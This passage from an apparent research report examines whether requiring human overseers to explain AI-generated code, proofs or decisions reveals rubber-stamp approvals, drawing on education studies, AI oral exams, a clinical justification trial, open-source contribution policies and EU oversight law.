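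None of the three trials gave people a formal way to say that they didn't understand. A participant who was lost at the gate could only keep trying until an explanation passed, and a student unsure about a suggestion had to accept or reject it. Real overseers could have a button that sends the output to someone else. People with AI advice rarely admit that they don't know, so overseers might not use the button much, but each use would identify an approval that should not go ahead, and no one would have to grade an explanation to find it.

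## Tests that question people about work they have submitted

Teachers face a version of the overseer problem when a student hands in a program that runs or an essay that reads well, because they have to find out whether the student understands it. Some teachers question students about their own work. These tests provide the closest available evidence on how well explanations reveal missing understanding, because they judge each student individually and researchers can compare that judgment with how the student does elsewhere.

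### Students who could not explain their own working code

In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021), Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen questioned adults taking an online introductory programming course in Finland in late 2020, before AI coding assistants were in common use. After an automatic grader tested each student's program, the student typed one-line answers to two or three questions about it. Any answer earned the marks, so students had little reason to bluff.

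In the first exercise, students wrote a function that joins the name of a musical note to its pitch, so that G and 4 become "G4". Among students whose program passed every test, 38% gave at least one wrong or irrelevant answer when asked about their program. After a second exercise, on loops, the figure was 30%. The questions on the first exercise varied a lot in difficulty.

| Question about the student's own function | Wrong answers, program worked | Wrong answers, program failed |
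| --- | --- | --- |
| What are the names of its two parameters? | 1 of 71 | 3 of 11 |
| Where do the parameter values come from on the test page? | 19 of 71 | 8 of 11 |
| How does returning a value differ from printing it? | 16 of 71 | 7 of 11 |

If we assume that students understood the material only when they wrote a working program, and that all who did so understood it, the question about parameter values has a detection rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 27%. Only 11 programs failed, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. A working program also doesn't prove understanding, since a student could have copied it or adjusted it at random until the tests passed.

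Later results suggest that many of the wrong answers reflected real gaps in understanding. Over the next four chapters of the course, students who had written a working function and answered every question correctly earned a median of 98% of the points. Those with a working function and at least one wrong answer earned a median of 50%. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 38%, and it would be that high only if every student with a working program had understood it.

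A second study, *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023), allows a narrower estimate. It tested 291 engineering students in spring 2021, at the start of their second programming course. Each student wrote a program to average rainfall figures, and nearly all the programs worked. Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions from each student's code, and 79 students (27%) got at least one wrong.

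Forty-two students failed to pick out the variable names in their own program, and half of them ticked a built-in function such as "print". Yet they earned at least as many course points as everyone else. Most of them probably understood their program but were unsure what counts as a variable. But students who wrongly answered the other two questions, about the order in which lines run and the purpose of a line, tended to earn fewer course points.

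At most 46 students missed one of those two questions, so at least 33 of the 79 missed only the variable names. If those 33 understood their programs and the 46 did not, the false alarm rate is 33 out of 245, or 13%. If all 291 students understood their programs, the rate is 27%. Course points are a rough guide to understanding because students could resubmit most exercises up to nine times.

### Explaining code in plain English

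Computing teachers also set "explain in plain English" questions, in which students say what a short piece of unfamiliar code does. This is closer to an overseer's position. Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, cite several studies in which people who understood code well also tended to be good at writing it and at tracing it (working out by hand what each line does). Explanations therefore reflect programming skill, but a correlation between general abilities doesn't show whether a particular person understood a particular program, which is what an explanation requirement has to establish.

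In the course that Smith and Zilles studied, an answer earned a mark only if it was correct, unambiguous and high-level. One question showed a function that adds up a list and divides by its length. The answer "the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list" failed because it only translates the code into English, while "finds the average" passed. Teachers want students to state the code's purpose because a student can translate code line by line without understanding it.

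This rule works for teachers because they know the code is correct. An overseer who sees a sum and a length might write "finds the average" without noticing that the code divides by the length of the wrong list. That high-level answer would describe what the code was supposed to do, while the clumsy transcription that teachers reject might show the fault.

Grading by regeneration, in which a language model rebuilds the code from the student's explanation, tries to avoid subjective marking. Smith and Zilles had GPT-4 do this for 6,380 past exam answers to 42 questions, which teaching assistants had already graded. An answer earned the mark if the rebuilt function passed every test case. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

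κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human and machine graders agreed with a kappa of 0.58, which researchers conventionally call moderate. If each had passed half of the answers, they would have agreed on 79% of them. Having GPT-4 write five versions and take a majority vote made no difference.

Most disagreements were over answers that the machine passed and the assistants failed. A line-by-line description contains everything GPT-4 needs to rebuild the code, so it passes whether or not the student understood the code's purpose. On a few questions the machine was too strict, failing answers that referred to variables in the original code.

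The method's value for oversight depends on what the tests check. Take the function that splits a $10.00 bill three ways and loses a cent. If the tests check that the rebuilt function behaves like the AI's function, an accurate transcription passes because it reproduces the missing cent. An overseer who writes "splits the bill so that the shares add up to the total" should fail, because the rebuilt function would get the $10.00 case right and the AI's function gets it wrong. That failure would be useful, since it shows that the overseer believes something false about the code and points to the fault. If the tests check what the function is supposed to do, the organisation could run them directly on the AI's function and would not need the explanation.

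Human grades are not a reliable standard either. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a study in which 28 graders of introductory programming work showed almost no consistency with one another, even though they shared a rubric. They were also inconsistent when they graded the same work twice. The assistants in Smith and Zilles's course must have been more consistent, because the machine could not otherwise have agreed with them as often as it did. But they had been trained, and usually at least two of them graded each answer and settled their differences. An organisation would have to pay for similar training and for more than one person to grade each answer.

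### Oral examinations of work done with AI

An oral examiner can follow up on a vague answer, and several universities have recently examined students this way in courses where students use AI. At Bar-Ilan University in Israel, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (*Explain Your Code*, 2026) used an AI examiner that reads each student's program and asks three questions about specific lines. Students type their answers, though the researchers call the exam oral. At New York University's Stern School of Business, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, 2026) had a voice agent question students about their course projects and a business case. At Utah State University, Fowles, Falor and colleagues (*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, 2026) had teaching assistants interview beginners about every assignment. In a small course at the University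 of Illinois, Challen and Zilles tried typed conversations about topics such as the Turing test.

| University | Students | Examiner | Length | Reported or implied cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Ilan | 247, in 546 sittings | AI, typed | 16 minutes | At most $1.37 per sitting for the AI models |
| NYU Stern | 36, then 37 | AI, spoken | 22, then 30 minutes on average | Under $1 for grading, or about $3.40 with voice at standard rates |
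| Utah State | 96, weekly | Teaching assistants | 15 minutes | About 24 staff hours a week |
| Illinois | 11 | AI, typed | 20 minutes | About $0.25 |

The Bar-Ilan results show that we can now learn little about people from the working programs they submit. Students could use AI freely. On one exercise, 161 of 162 programs scored at least 90 out of 100 on automatic tests, but the oral scores for the same programs ranged from 15 to 93. On the last exercise, the correlation between oral scores and an AI reviewer's ratings of code quality was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

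The examination at NYU was created because of a gap between students' written work and their live answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos report that students handed in thoughtful analyses but that many could not talk through a single decision in them. This is the teachers' impression from class discussions, which they did not quantify.

Sarne and colleagues found that oral scores correlated with students' grades in the rest of their degree (0.42), whereas code quality did not. This is some evidence that the examination measures a real ability, but good students may also score higher because they write more fluently. Students who typed more got higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the correlation to 0.35. No human examiner questioned the same students, so nobody knows how many low scorers understood their code, and the detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

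Students' scores in two Bar-Ilan examinations by AI, usually about three weeks apart and on different programs, had a correlation of only 0.31. The correlation can be similarly low with human examiners. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.34.

Teachers can deal with this by averaging. If r is the correlation between two examinations, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k examinations as

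kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r at 0.31, it takes nine examinations to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common target for decisions about individuals. A manager could use the average over nine programs to learn which overseers generally understand what they approve, but not whether one of them understood a particular change. The low correlation may partly reflect real differences in how well a person understands each program, which an explanation requirement ought to detect. To separate these differences from random error, researchers would have to examine people twice on the same program, as Sarne and colleagues propose.

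The Utah State interviews provide more evidence about deterrence. They counted for 70% of each assignment's grade, and students could use AI as they liked. The share of code that students pasted in rose from 61% the year before to 68%, yet scores on identical supervised exams did not fall. In a survey, 90% of students said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and most prepared by rereading it. A deterrent should have these effects, but the course also replaced its lectures with videos and exercises in the same term, so the interviews may not be the only cause.

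### Consistent graders and correct graders

AI graders can be very consistent. When Sarne and colleagues had their grader mark 50 transcripts five more times each, 241 of the 250 new scores fell within five points of the original. At NYU, three language models from different companies graded each transcript independently, then read one another's assessments and revised their own. In the first group of students, all three gave the same mark on a part of the rubric 29% of the time before revising and 74% afterwards. In the second group, the figures were 49% and 86%.

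Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement before it, since the models may simply have moved towards one another. Before discussion, one model's grades were 3.3 points higher than another's on a 20-point scale, so a student near a pass mark could have passed or failed depending on which company's model did the grading.

Checks against human judgement have been informal. The NYU instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 examinations in the first group, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of the most generous model. After reading the evidence cited by the stricter models, the instructor accepted most of their deductions. Those models may have been right, or their well-documented arguments may just have been persuasive. At Bar-Ilan, five students appealed against their oral scores, and staff sided with all five.

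A single AI grader can also make the same mistake about many people. On the last Bar-Ilan exercise, the AI that reviewed students' code deducted points in 148 of 216 reviews for a fault in a file that the teachers had supplied. The mistake affected the code score, not the oral score, but an AI grading explanations could similarly misread the work being explained and fail everyone who had read it correctly.

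It can also be hard to tell whether an answer reflects the student's knowledge or the examiner's. Fortune (2026) reports that the NYU agent gives clues to students who stumble, and they can build good answers from those clues. Challen and Zilles designed their rubric to account for this. Students get full credit for a point they make unprompted or after a general request such as "Can you say more?", partial credit if they need a specific question, and none for repeating what the examiner said.

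Challen and Zilles tested this with language models playing students. They invented an ecological method, the Korvath Procedure, as the topic because a model told to act ignorant about a real topic tends to let its knowledge slip. Six of the simulated students knew nothing and tried tactics such as confidently making things up or coaxing out the answer, and all six got the lowest grade. This result is less impressive because Challen and Zilles revised the system until it behaved as they wanted. An overseer who bluffs would also have the AI's output to read from. When Challen and Zilles reviewed the conversations with real students, they found that the grading still needed work to credit only what the student had contributed.

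### Open explanations, specific questions and predictions

Lehtinen and colleagues' first study gives some reason to prefer specific questions. Students who gave wrong answers to the fairly precise questions about the first function scored much lower later in the course. In the second exercise, students had to describe what their outer and inner loops were responsible for, and many replied with true but irrelevant remarks such as "Outer loop executes first." Students who answered these questions wrongly also did worse later (71% of points compared with 86%), but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the open-ended wording weakened the link between wrong answers and later scores.

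Questions about what a program does when it runs are harder than questions about its text. The 2023 paper describes a small trial in which students correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the text of their own Java programs, but fewer than half of those about how the programs ran. They felt fairly confident about both. So questions about behaviour seem better at catching overconfident people, whereas someone can answer a question about the text by looking at the screen.

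Questions of this kind can require an overseer to predict a program's output, which takes almost no writing. However, an overseer who is allowed to run the code can answer without understanding it.

Teachers with experience of oral examinations recommend asking students to extend or change their program on the spot, because students can rehearse an explanation of finished work. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports this advice from an online workshop attended by about 70 computing educators. One teacher said that students who had done their own work answered within thirty seconds and went straight to the right place in their code, while others spent the full ten minutes searching their submission. The teachers were recalling these cases and may already have suspected the students who struggled. Still, their accounts suggest that how quickly someone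 answers and finds the relevant part of their work could reveal something that a written explanation hides.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) recommends that students explain AI-assisted work, and also test it, modify it and account for their decisions. Its suggestions include having them locate a defect and handle a change request some time after the original task.

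None of the courses described here planted errors in students' programs. The Bar-Ilan examiner came closest, because it could ask a student to explain a real flaw it had found, but this tells the student where to look. Searching for a planted error takes little verbal skill, since people can point to a faulty line without explaining it. But someone has to create a realistic fault for each artifact and make sure it never reaches a customer. Written explanations are easier to collect and can reveal misunderstandings that nobody anticipated. Until researchers give the same people all of these tests on the same artifact, we won't know how much less accurate written explanations are.

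### People who understand but cannot say so

Some false alarms come from language. Many students in Lehtinen and colleagues' first study were not native English speakers, and the researchers often could not tell whether an answer showed a misunderstanding or poor wording. One student wrote that a returned value can be used elsewhere in the program but that a printed value "can't be accessed". Read literally, this is wrong, because anyone can read the printed value on the screen. But the student may well have meant that the rest of the program can't use the value, which is correct.

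Speaking under time pressure makes the problem worse. An international student at NYU said the difficulty was sometimes putting thoughts into English under pressure, rather than knowing the material. In the first group, 83% of those who answered a survey found the examination more stressful than a written one. The software caused some of this stress. The agent often asked several questions at once, and after five seconds of silence it asked whether the student was still there. After some repairs, including a calmer voice and fewer questions asked at once, the figure in the second group was 63%.

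Some students with anxiety-related accommodations told Ipeirotis and Rizakos that the AI examiner was less stressful than a usual exam. But the researchers have not tested whether scores are equally accurate for different groups of students, and they recommend adjustable pacing, a practice run and a text-based alternative. At Bar-Ilan, students could choose between Hebrew and English, and those entitled to extra time got it automatically. Employers could easily copy these measures. For example, an engineer in a multinational company could explain code in their first language, and a language model could grade the explanation.

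Difficulty with words isn't limited to second-language speakers. Some participants in Akbar and colleagues' workshop had seen students break down on "what if" questions about projects they had done themselves, and found it increasingly hard to tell weak understanding from weak communication.

Professional overseers should make fewer vocabulary mistakes than students, since a working programmer knows what a variable is. But they may struggle to explain their approvals, because much of their skill is recognition. An experienced reviewer who has seen a hundred similar changes would notice at once if something were off, but may write only "standard pattern, looks fine". That explanation would fail even though the approval was not a rubber stamp, and it would read the same as one from a colleague who had not looked. The student studies can't show how often this happens, because beginners have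 little of this expertise.

Real gaps in understanding may be more common among professional overseers than among students. The Finnish students were explaining short programs they had just written, and about a third still got something wrong. Overseers explain code they did not write, and often much more of it. A teacher also sets the exercise and knows what a right answer looks like, whereas an employer may have nobody who understands the code better than the overseer does.

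Giving people who fail the written explanation a different kind of test, such as predicting what the code will do in a new case, could reduce false alarms. Suppose each test flags 80% of rubber stamps and 20% of informed approvals, and the two tests err independently. Flagging only people who fail both would reduce the false alarm rate from 20% to 4% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%. In the earlier example of 1,000 approvals, 300 of them rubber stamps, this would flag 192 rubber stamps and 28 informed approvals, so 87% of flags would be right instead of 63%. People who don't understand an artifact will probably tend to fail both tests, so the detection rate would probably fall by less.

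## Workplaces and rules that demand reasons or explanations

Students know an examiner will question them, but only until the course ends. Professionals make similar decisions every day for years, so a requirement to explain them must still work after the novelty wears off. The strongest field evidence comes from medicine, where researchers asked clinicians to type a reason for certain antibiotic prescriptions.

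### A typed reason for each doubtful prescription

Antibiotics do nothing for colds and flu, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In 2016, Daniella Meeker and colleagues reported a trial with 248 clinicians at 47 primary-care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Every clinician received education about the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to none, some or all of three measures for 18 months.

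One measure, called accountable justification, was a prompt in the electronic patient record that asked clinicians for a written reason when they ordered an antibiotic for an illness that probably didn't need one. The prompt warned that the reason would be visible in the patient's record, and that an empty box would appear there as "no justification given". Clinicians could avoid either entry by cancelling the order. Another measure suggested other treatments on the screen. The last was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", who prescribed the fewest unneeded antibiotics.

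The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for these illnesses. The follow-up study used its own statistical model, so its figures for the end of the trial differ slightly from the original ones.

| | Start of trial | End of trial | End of trial, as estimated in the follow-up | One year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
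| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Monthly comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points among clinicians who had to give reasons, but it also fell by 11 points in the control group. The prompt's estimated effect is therefore a 7-point reduction, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 9. USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, a press release from one researcher's institute, mistakenly gives the full 18 points as the reduction compared with controls. Seven points is still a large effect, because these clinicians would have ended at about 12% instead of 5% if they had improved only as much as the controls.

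In a smaller pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the fall was not significantly linked to any of the measures. A company that started requiring explanations without a control group could see a similar improvement and wrongly credit the requirement.

After the main trial, the researchers ended the measures and followed prescribing for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the clinicians who no longer had to give reasons partly returned to their old habits, while the control group kept improving. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the clinicians who had received the monthly emails still did reliably better than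 the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians may quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

### Why the prompt deterred people without detecting anything

The trial's published plan, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, describes the aim as deterring inappropriate prescribing by "well-informed clinicians". The researchers suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines, whereas most earlier campaigns had assumed they didn't and tried to educate them. For example, a doctor may prescribe an antibiotic for a cold because the patient expects one, but would rather not write that reason where colleagues can read it.

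The researchers counted prescriptions, but nobody graded the reasons or tested what each clinician understood, so the trial can't provide a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The follow-up suggests that the prompt taught clinicians little. If it had filled a gap in their knowledge, prescribing should have stayed low for longer after the prompt disappeared.

This is encouraging for dealing with careless overseers, who may read the artifact or withhold approval rather than put a weak reason on record. It is less relevant to overconfident overseers, who would type a sincere reason and approve the artifact anyway.

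The clinicians responded to having to justify themselves, while the airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment did not. The prompt may have worked on experienced clinicians because they had to justify a particular prescription as they ordered it, whereas the pilots were accountable for their performance in general. It may also matter that someone could read the clinicians' reasons later, since clinicians dismiss many other medical alerts by typing stock reasons.

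Unlike an ordinary explanation requirement, the prompt appeared only when the diagnosis suggested that the prescription was a mistake, and it put the extra work on the choice that was usually wrong. Most AI outputs that reach an overseer are fine, so extra work on every approval would discourage good approvals along with bad ones. An employer could copy the trial more closely by asking for a written reason only in doubtful cases, such as when an overseer approves code that has failed an automated test.

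### Open-source projects that require contributors to explain their code

Software has no comparable trial, but it has many written rules. Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, known as pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. AI has made pull requests much quicker to produce but not quicker to review. A contributor who submits AI-written code is its first overseer, because submitting the code amounts to approving it. The maintainer is the second overseer. The new rules mostly apply to the contributor.

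Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI-assisted contributions. Of these policies, 78% allow AI assistance, 51% require contributors to disclose it, and 74% require human involvement. Human involvement can mean very different things. The user-interface tool Storybook asks for a real person behind every pull request, while Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, expects contributors to be able to explain every line.

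Some software projects require contributors to understand how the code works. The Ghostty terminal project tells people not to contribute unless they can explain, without AI's help, what their changes do and how those changes interact with the rest of the system. Contributors may question an AI agent to gain that understanding before they submit. The *AI Policy* of SciPy, a widely used scientific computing library, also requires contributors to be able to explain the existing code related to their change, and forbids using AI to write the description. NumPy's *AI Policy*, largely based on SciPy's, contains the same duty to explain.

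Other projects ask for something closer to a justification. Xarray's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to the data-analysis library to be able to explain "why each change is correct", and lists "This is what Claude came up with" as an unacceptable explanation. The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, is stricter. It requires contributors to post a human-written description that covers every line they did not write themselves and justifies why it is correct and appropriate.

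A few policies rely on questions. LLVM is a large collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Under its *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors should be able to answer questions about their work during review. Loop's *AI usage policy* lets maintainers ask specific questions when they suspect that someone submitted a pull request automatically, and close the request if that person "cannot reasonably demonstrate understanding".

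Only Graphite's rule fully matches the definition of an explanation requirement, because it makes everyone who uses AI-written material explain it in writing before review. Most of the others require contributors to be *able* to explain their code, a promise that nobody tests unless a maintainer asks. Xarray, SciPy and NumPy do expect people to write their own descriptions, which matters because a contributor can supply an AI-generated one without having read the code. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of how 67 open-source projects govern AI contributions, reports that the maintainers of one project complained that AI-generated descriptions were nearly word-for-word accounts of the code changes and added nothing.

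### How maintainers enforce the rules, and with what results

SciPy rejects any pull request whose author has not disclosed whether they used AI. LLVM's procedure is more gradual. A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy first pastes a standard reply asking the contributor to justify why the change is valuable enough to review. Maintainers can then label it "extractive", meaning that it takes more of the project's time and effort than it is worth, and finally ask moderators to lock the conversation. Maintainers are judging whether the change is worth their time, so a contributor who understands a change perfectly could still fail, and one who doesn't could get a small, useful fix through.

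*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of policies, found that closing the pull request is the most common countermeasure against low-quality AI contributions, at 48.4%. The database project rqlite states in its policy that maintainers may close such contributions without comment. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", or careless AI-generated content, and found that maintainers had closed most of them without comment or review. The reasons they did give included failed builds, unreasonable size, and that a change "looks AI to me".

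Reviewers are short of time, so it is understandable when they close a suspicious contribution without questioning the contributor. But a silent closure leaves no record of whether the contributor understood the code, so we cannot tell from these records how many rubber stamps the rules catch or how many competent people they turn away.

The maintainers' impressions are mixed. In *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy by disallowing writing code using AI*, Jake called SciPy's policy "somewhat helpful" a few months after it took effect, but he still saw quite a few new contributors give an issue to a coding agent and immediately submit the result. He wrote that discussing such a change was pointless because the reviewer ends up prompting the model indirectly. He proposed requiring first-time contributors to write their own code. Another participant objected that many of the suggested measures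 assume contributors are cooperative and read the guidelines, but that such contributors were never the problem.

A rule can also work by discouraging people from submitting code they don't understand, which would not show up in the pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review. That is consistent with some benefit, but the projects chose whether to adopt a policy, and those with active reviewers may be more likely to write one. The policies also combine several rules, so nobody can tell how much the duty to explain contributed.

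The record is also short, since the median adoption date among the repositories Yang and colleagues studied was November 2025. They also point out that making people responsible for explaining their contributions raises the bar for taking part. This could exclude some beginners a project would like to train. LLVM tries to avoid this by advising newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand.

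### What practitioners recommend

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources in which programmers discuss losing track of code that AI wrote for them, published between February 2025 and September 2026. They define cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Working code and passing tests can hide the gap until something breaks. One source claims that fixing an incident can then take four hours instead of ten minutes.

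Many of the sources recommend what the review calls comprehension gates, where developers must show that they understand AI-generated code before they accept or merge it. The simplest is a personal rule never to ship code one can't explain. Another source recommends that developers explain how the code normally works, how it can fail, and why they chose that approach. The question about failure is useful because someone can describe the normal case by reading the code aloud. Under one proposal, a coding agent would quiz developers and block their changes until they can explain them, much like Sankaranarayanan's gate. Another proposal is a quarterly audit in which two engineers try to explain each frequently changed file.

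Tavantzis and colleagues recommend using code review as a comprehension gate, where a missing explanation is a gap to close before merging rather than a reason to reject the change. They also advise organisations not to judge individuals by comprehension scores, because people would then hide what they don't understand. That advice is sensible if the purpose is to help people learn, but it conflicts with using explanations to find out who is rubber-stamping, which requires judging individuals, at least for the approval in question.

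The review is good evidence that working developers recognise the problem and have proposed these remedies, but it provides no evidence that the remedies work. Of the 76 sources, 58 are articles by practitioners and 11 come from companies or vendors, and the review reports no controlled test of a comprehension gate. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately do not count how often each idea appears, because people who blog about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical.

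The sources are not fully independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after a widely read post on cognitive debt by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, who also co-wrote the review. The reviewers left out sources that only restated her position, but ten people who recommend a gate after reading the same post still provide less support than ten who arrived at the idea separately.

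Interviews avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose whom to ask. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. They also found that agent-written code enters systems faster than developers can understand and review it. Some participants take the opposite approach to those who recommend gates. They keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to rebuild and check the code whenever necessary, instead of trying to understand all of it.

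### Mathematicians who rework AI-generated proofs

In mathematics, a person can study a proof until they understand it, or a computer can check it without anyone understanding it.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many results in computer science depended on the assumption that no method could do substantially better. The paper refutes this assumption with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

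The following month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the paper on his blog that November. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

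Reworking a proof in this way is a much more demanding form of explanation than describing it. Someone can paraphrase a proof by replacing its words, but to simplify it they need to know which steps the conclusion depends on, because removing the wrong one breaks the argument. To strengthen it, they usually have to find a step that is looser than it needs to be. Other mathematicians can then check the new version and are likely to find any mistakes.

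Programmers do something similar when they restructure code without changing what it does. One source in Tavantzis and colleagues' review recommends this as a way to rebuild understanding, on the grounds that people can't improve what they don't understand. But an AI can also restructure code or simplify a proof, so a reworked version is good evidence of understanding only if the overseer did the work. The two mathematics papers also come from experts who chose to study these proofs closely and succeeded. They can't show how often less motivated people would fail, or how many would pass by handing the job back to the AI.

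The alternative is a proof checker such as Lean. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks whether every step follows from earlier ones. If they all do, the theorem is true as stated, even if nobody can explain why. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement may be only a page long when the proof runs to hundreds.

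An overseer whose only job is to keep false theorems out of use could therefore approve a checked proof after reading just the theorem's statement. This would not be a rubber stamp in the sense that matters most for safety, because a faulty proof would have failed the check. Requiring the overseer to explain the whole proof would add a lot of work but almost no protection. Mathematicians have other reasons to understand proofs, such as using the ideas elsewhere.

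Some software can benefit from the same approach. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request that includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler change preserves the behaviour of programs. The policy calls this "a strong signal of value and correctness", and the proof is just as strong if the contributor doesn't understand it.

However, most software has no complete formal specification. A check that the shares add up to the total would catch the missing cent in the bill-splitting function, but somebody has to think of that check. Where a checker is available, it would therefore make more sense to have the overseer explain what the specification guarantees and what it leaves out than to have them explain the code.

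### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or access to public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and decide not to use that output or to override it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

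These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. As the National Law Review reported that month, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to understand and do, much like the open-source rules. It does not require them to explain anything, and it contains no test of whether a particular person understood a particular output. Its strictest provision applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This makes a mistake less likely if both look carefully, but two people can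 rubber-stamp the same match. Ordinary coding assistants and AI-generated proofs generally fall outside the high-risk category.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2018, European regulators endorsed guidelines meant to close the loophole that Green describes in such rules. Under the guidelines, oversight must be meaningful and not just "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

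The UK regulator's guidance comes closest to requiring an explanation. If reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. This test is better than judging by the agreement rate alone, but the guidance does not specify how reviewers should show their assessment. They could do so with a written explanation or a record of the planted errors they had caught.

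The AI Act creates one right to an explanation, in Article 86, but it belongs to the person affected by a decision. For example, someone who is refused a loan with the help of a high-risk system will be able to ask the lender what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The lender answers only after the decision, and only if the applicant asks. The article does not require the employee who approved the refusal to write the answer, so the lender could send one written by its legal department or by the AI system itself.

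## Explanations that pass without understanding

Requiring explanations distinguishes overseers who understand an artifact from those who don't only if those who don't find it markedly harder to give a passing explanation. It can be harder because it takes more time or effort, or because they are more likely to fail. If overseers can bluff as easily as they can explain honestly, and are as likely to pass, then passing is no evidence of understanding. Economists apply the same condition to university degrees, from which employers can infer ability only if less able people find them harder to earn.

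A careless overseer can either read the artifact properly or bluff. Let r be the minutes it takes to read and understand it, e the minutes to explain it afterwards, b the minutes to write a bluff, and L the minutes lost when an explanation fails. If the requirement catches a share d of bluffs and wrongly fails a share f of honest explanations, reading costs r + e + fL on average and bluffing costs b + dL. Reading is therefore cheaper when

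(d − f)L > r + e − b.

Suppose that reading an output takes 12 minutes, explaining it takes 3 and bluffing takes 1. If the check fails 80% of bluffs and 20% of genuine explanations, an overseer is better off reading when the penalty for a failed explanation is equivalent to more than about 23 minutes of work. If the check catches only 30% of bluffs and still fails 20% of genuine explanations, the penalty has to be equivalent to more than 140 minutes.

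The writing experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests how little time it can take to bluff an explanation. Students who accepted all eight AI suggestions without having to give reasons took a median of 53 seconds. Those who accepted all eight and had to write a reason for each took 123 seconds, or about nine more seconds per reason. Their reasons were typically short and superficial, and some students pasted the same one several times. More selective students who gave reasons took more than twice as long. Nobody graded the reasons, so bluffing well enough to pass would probably have taken longer.

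### What clinicians write when they override an alert

Hospital software warns prescribers about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and dangerous drug combinations, and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. Many clinicians enter these reasons every day, so their records show what people write once doing so has become routine.

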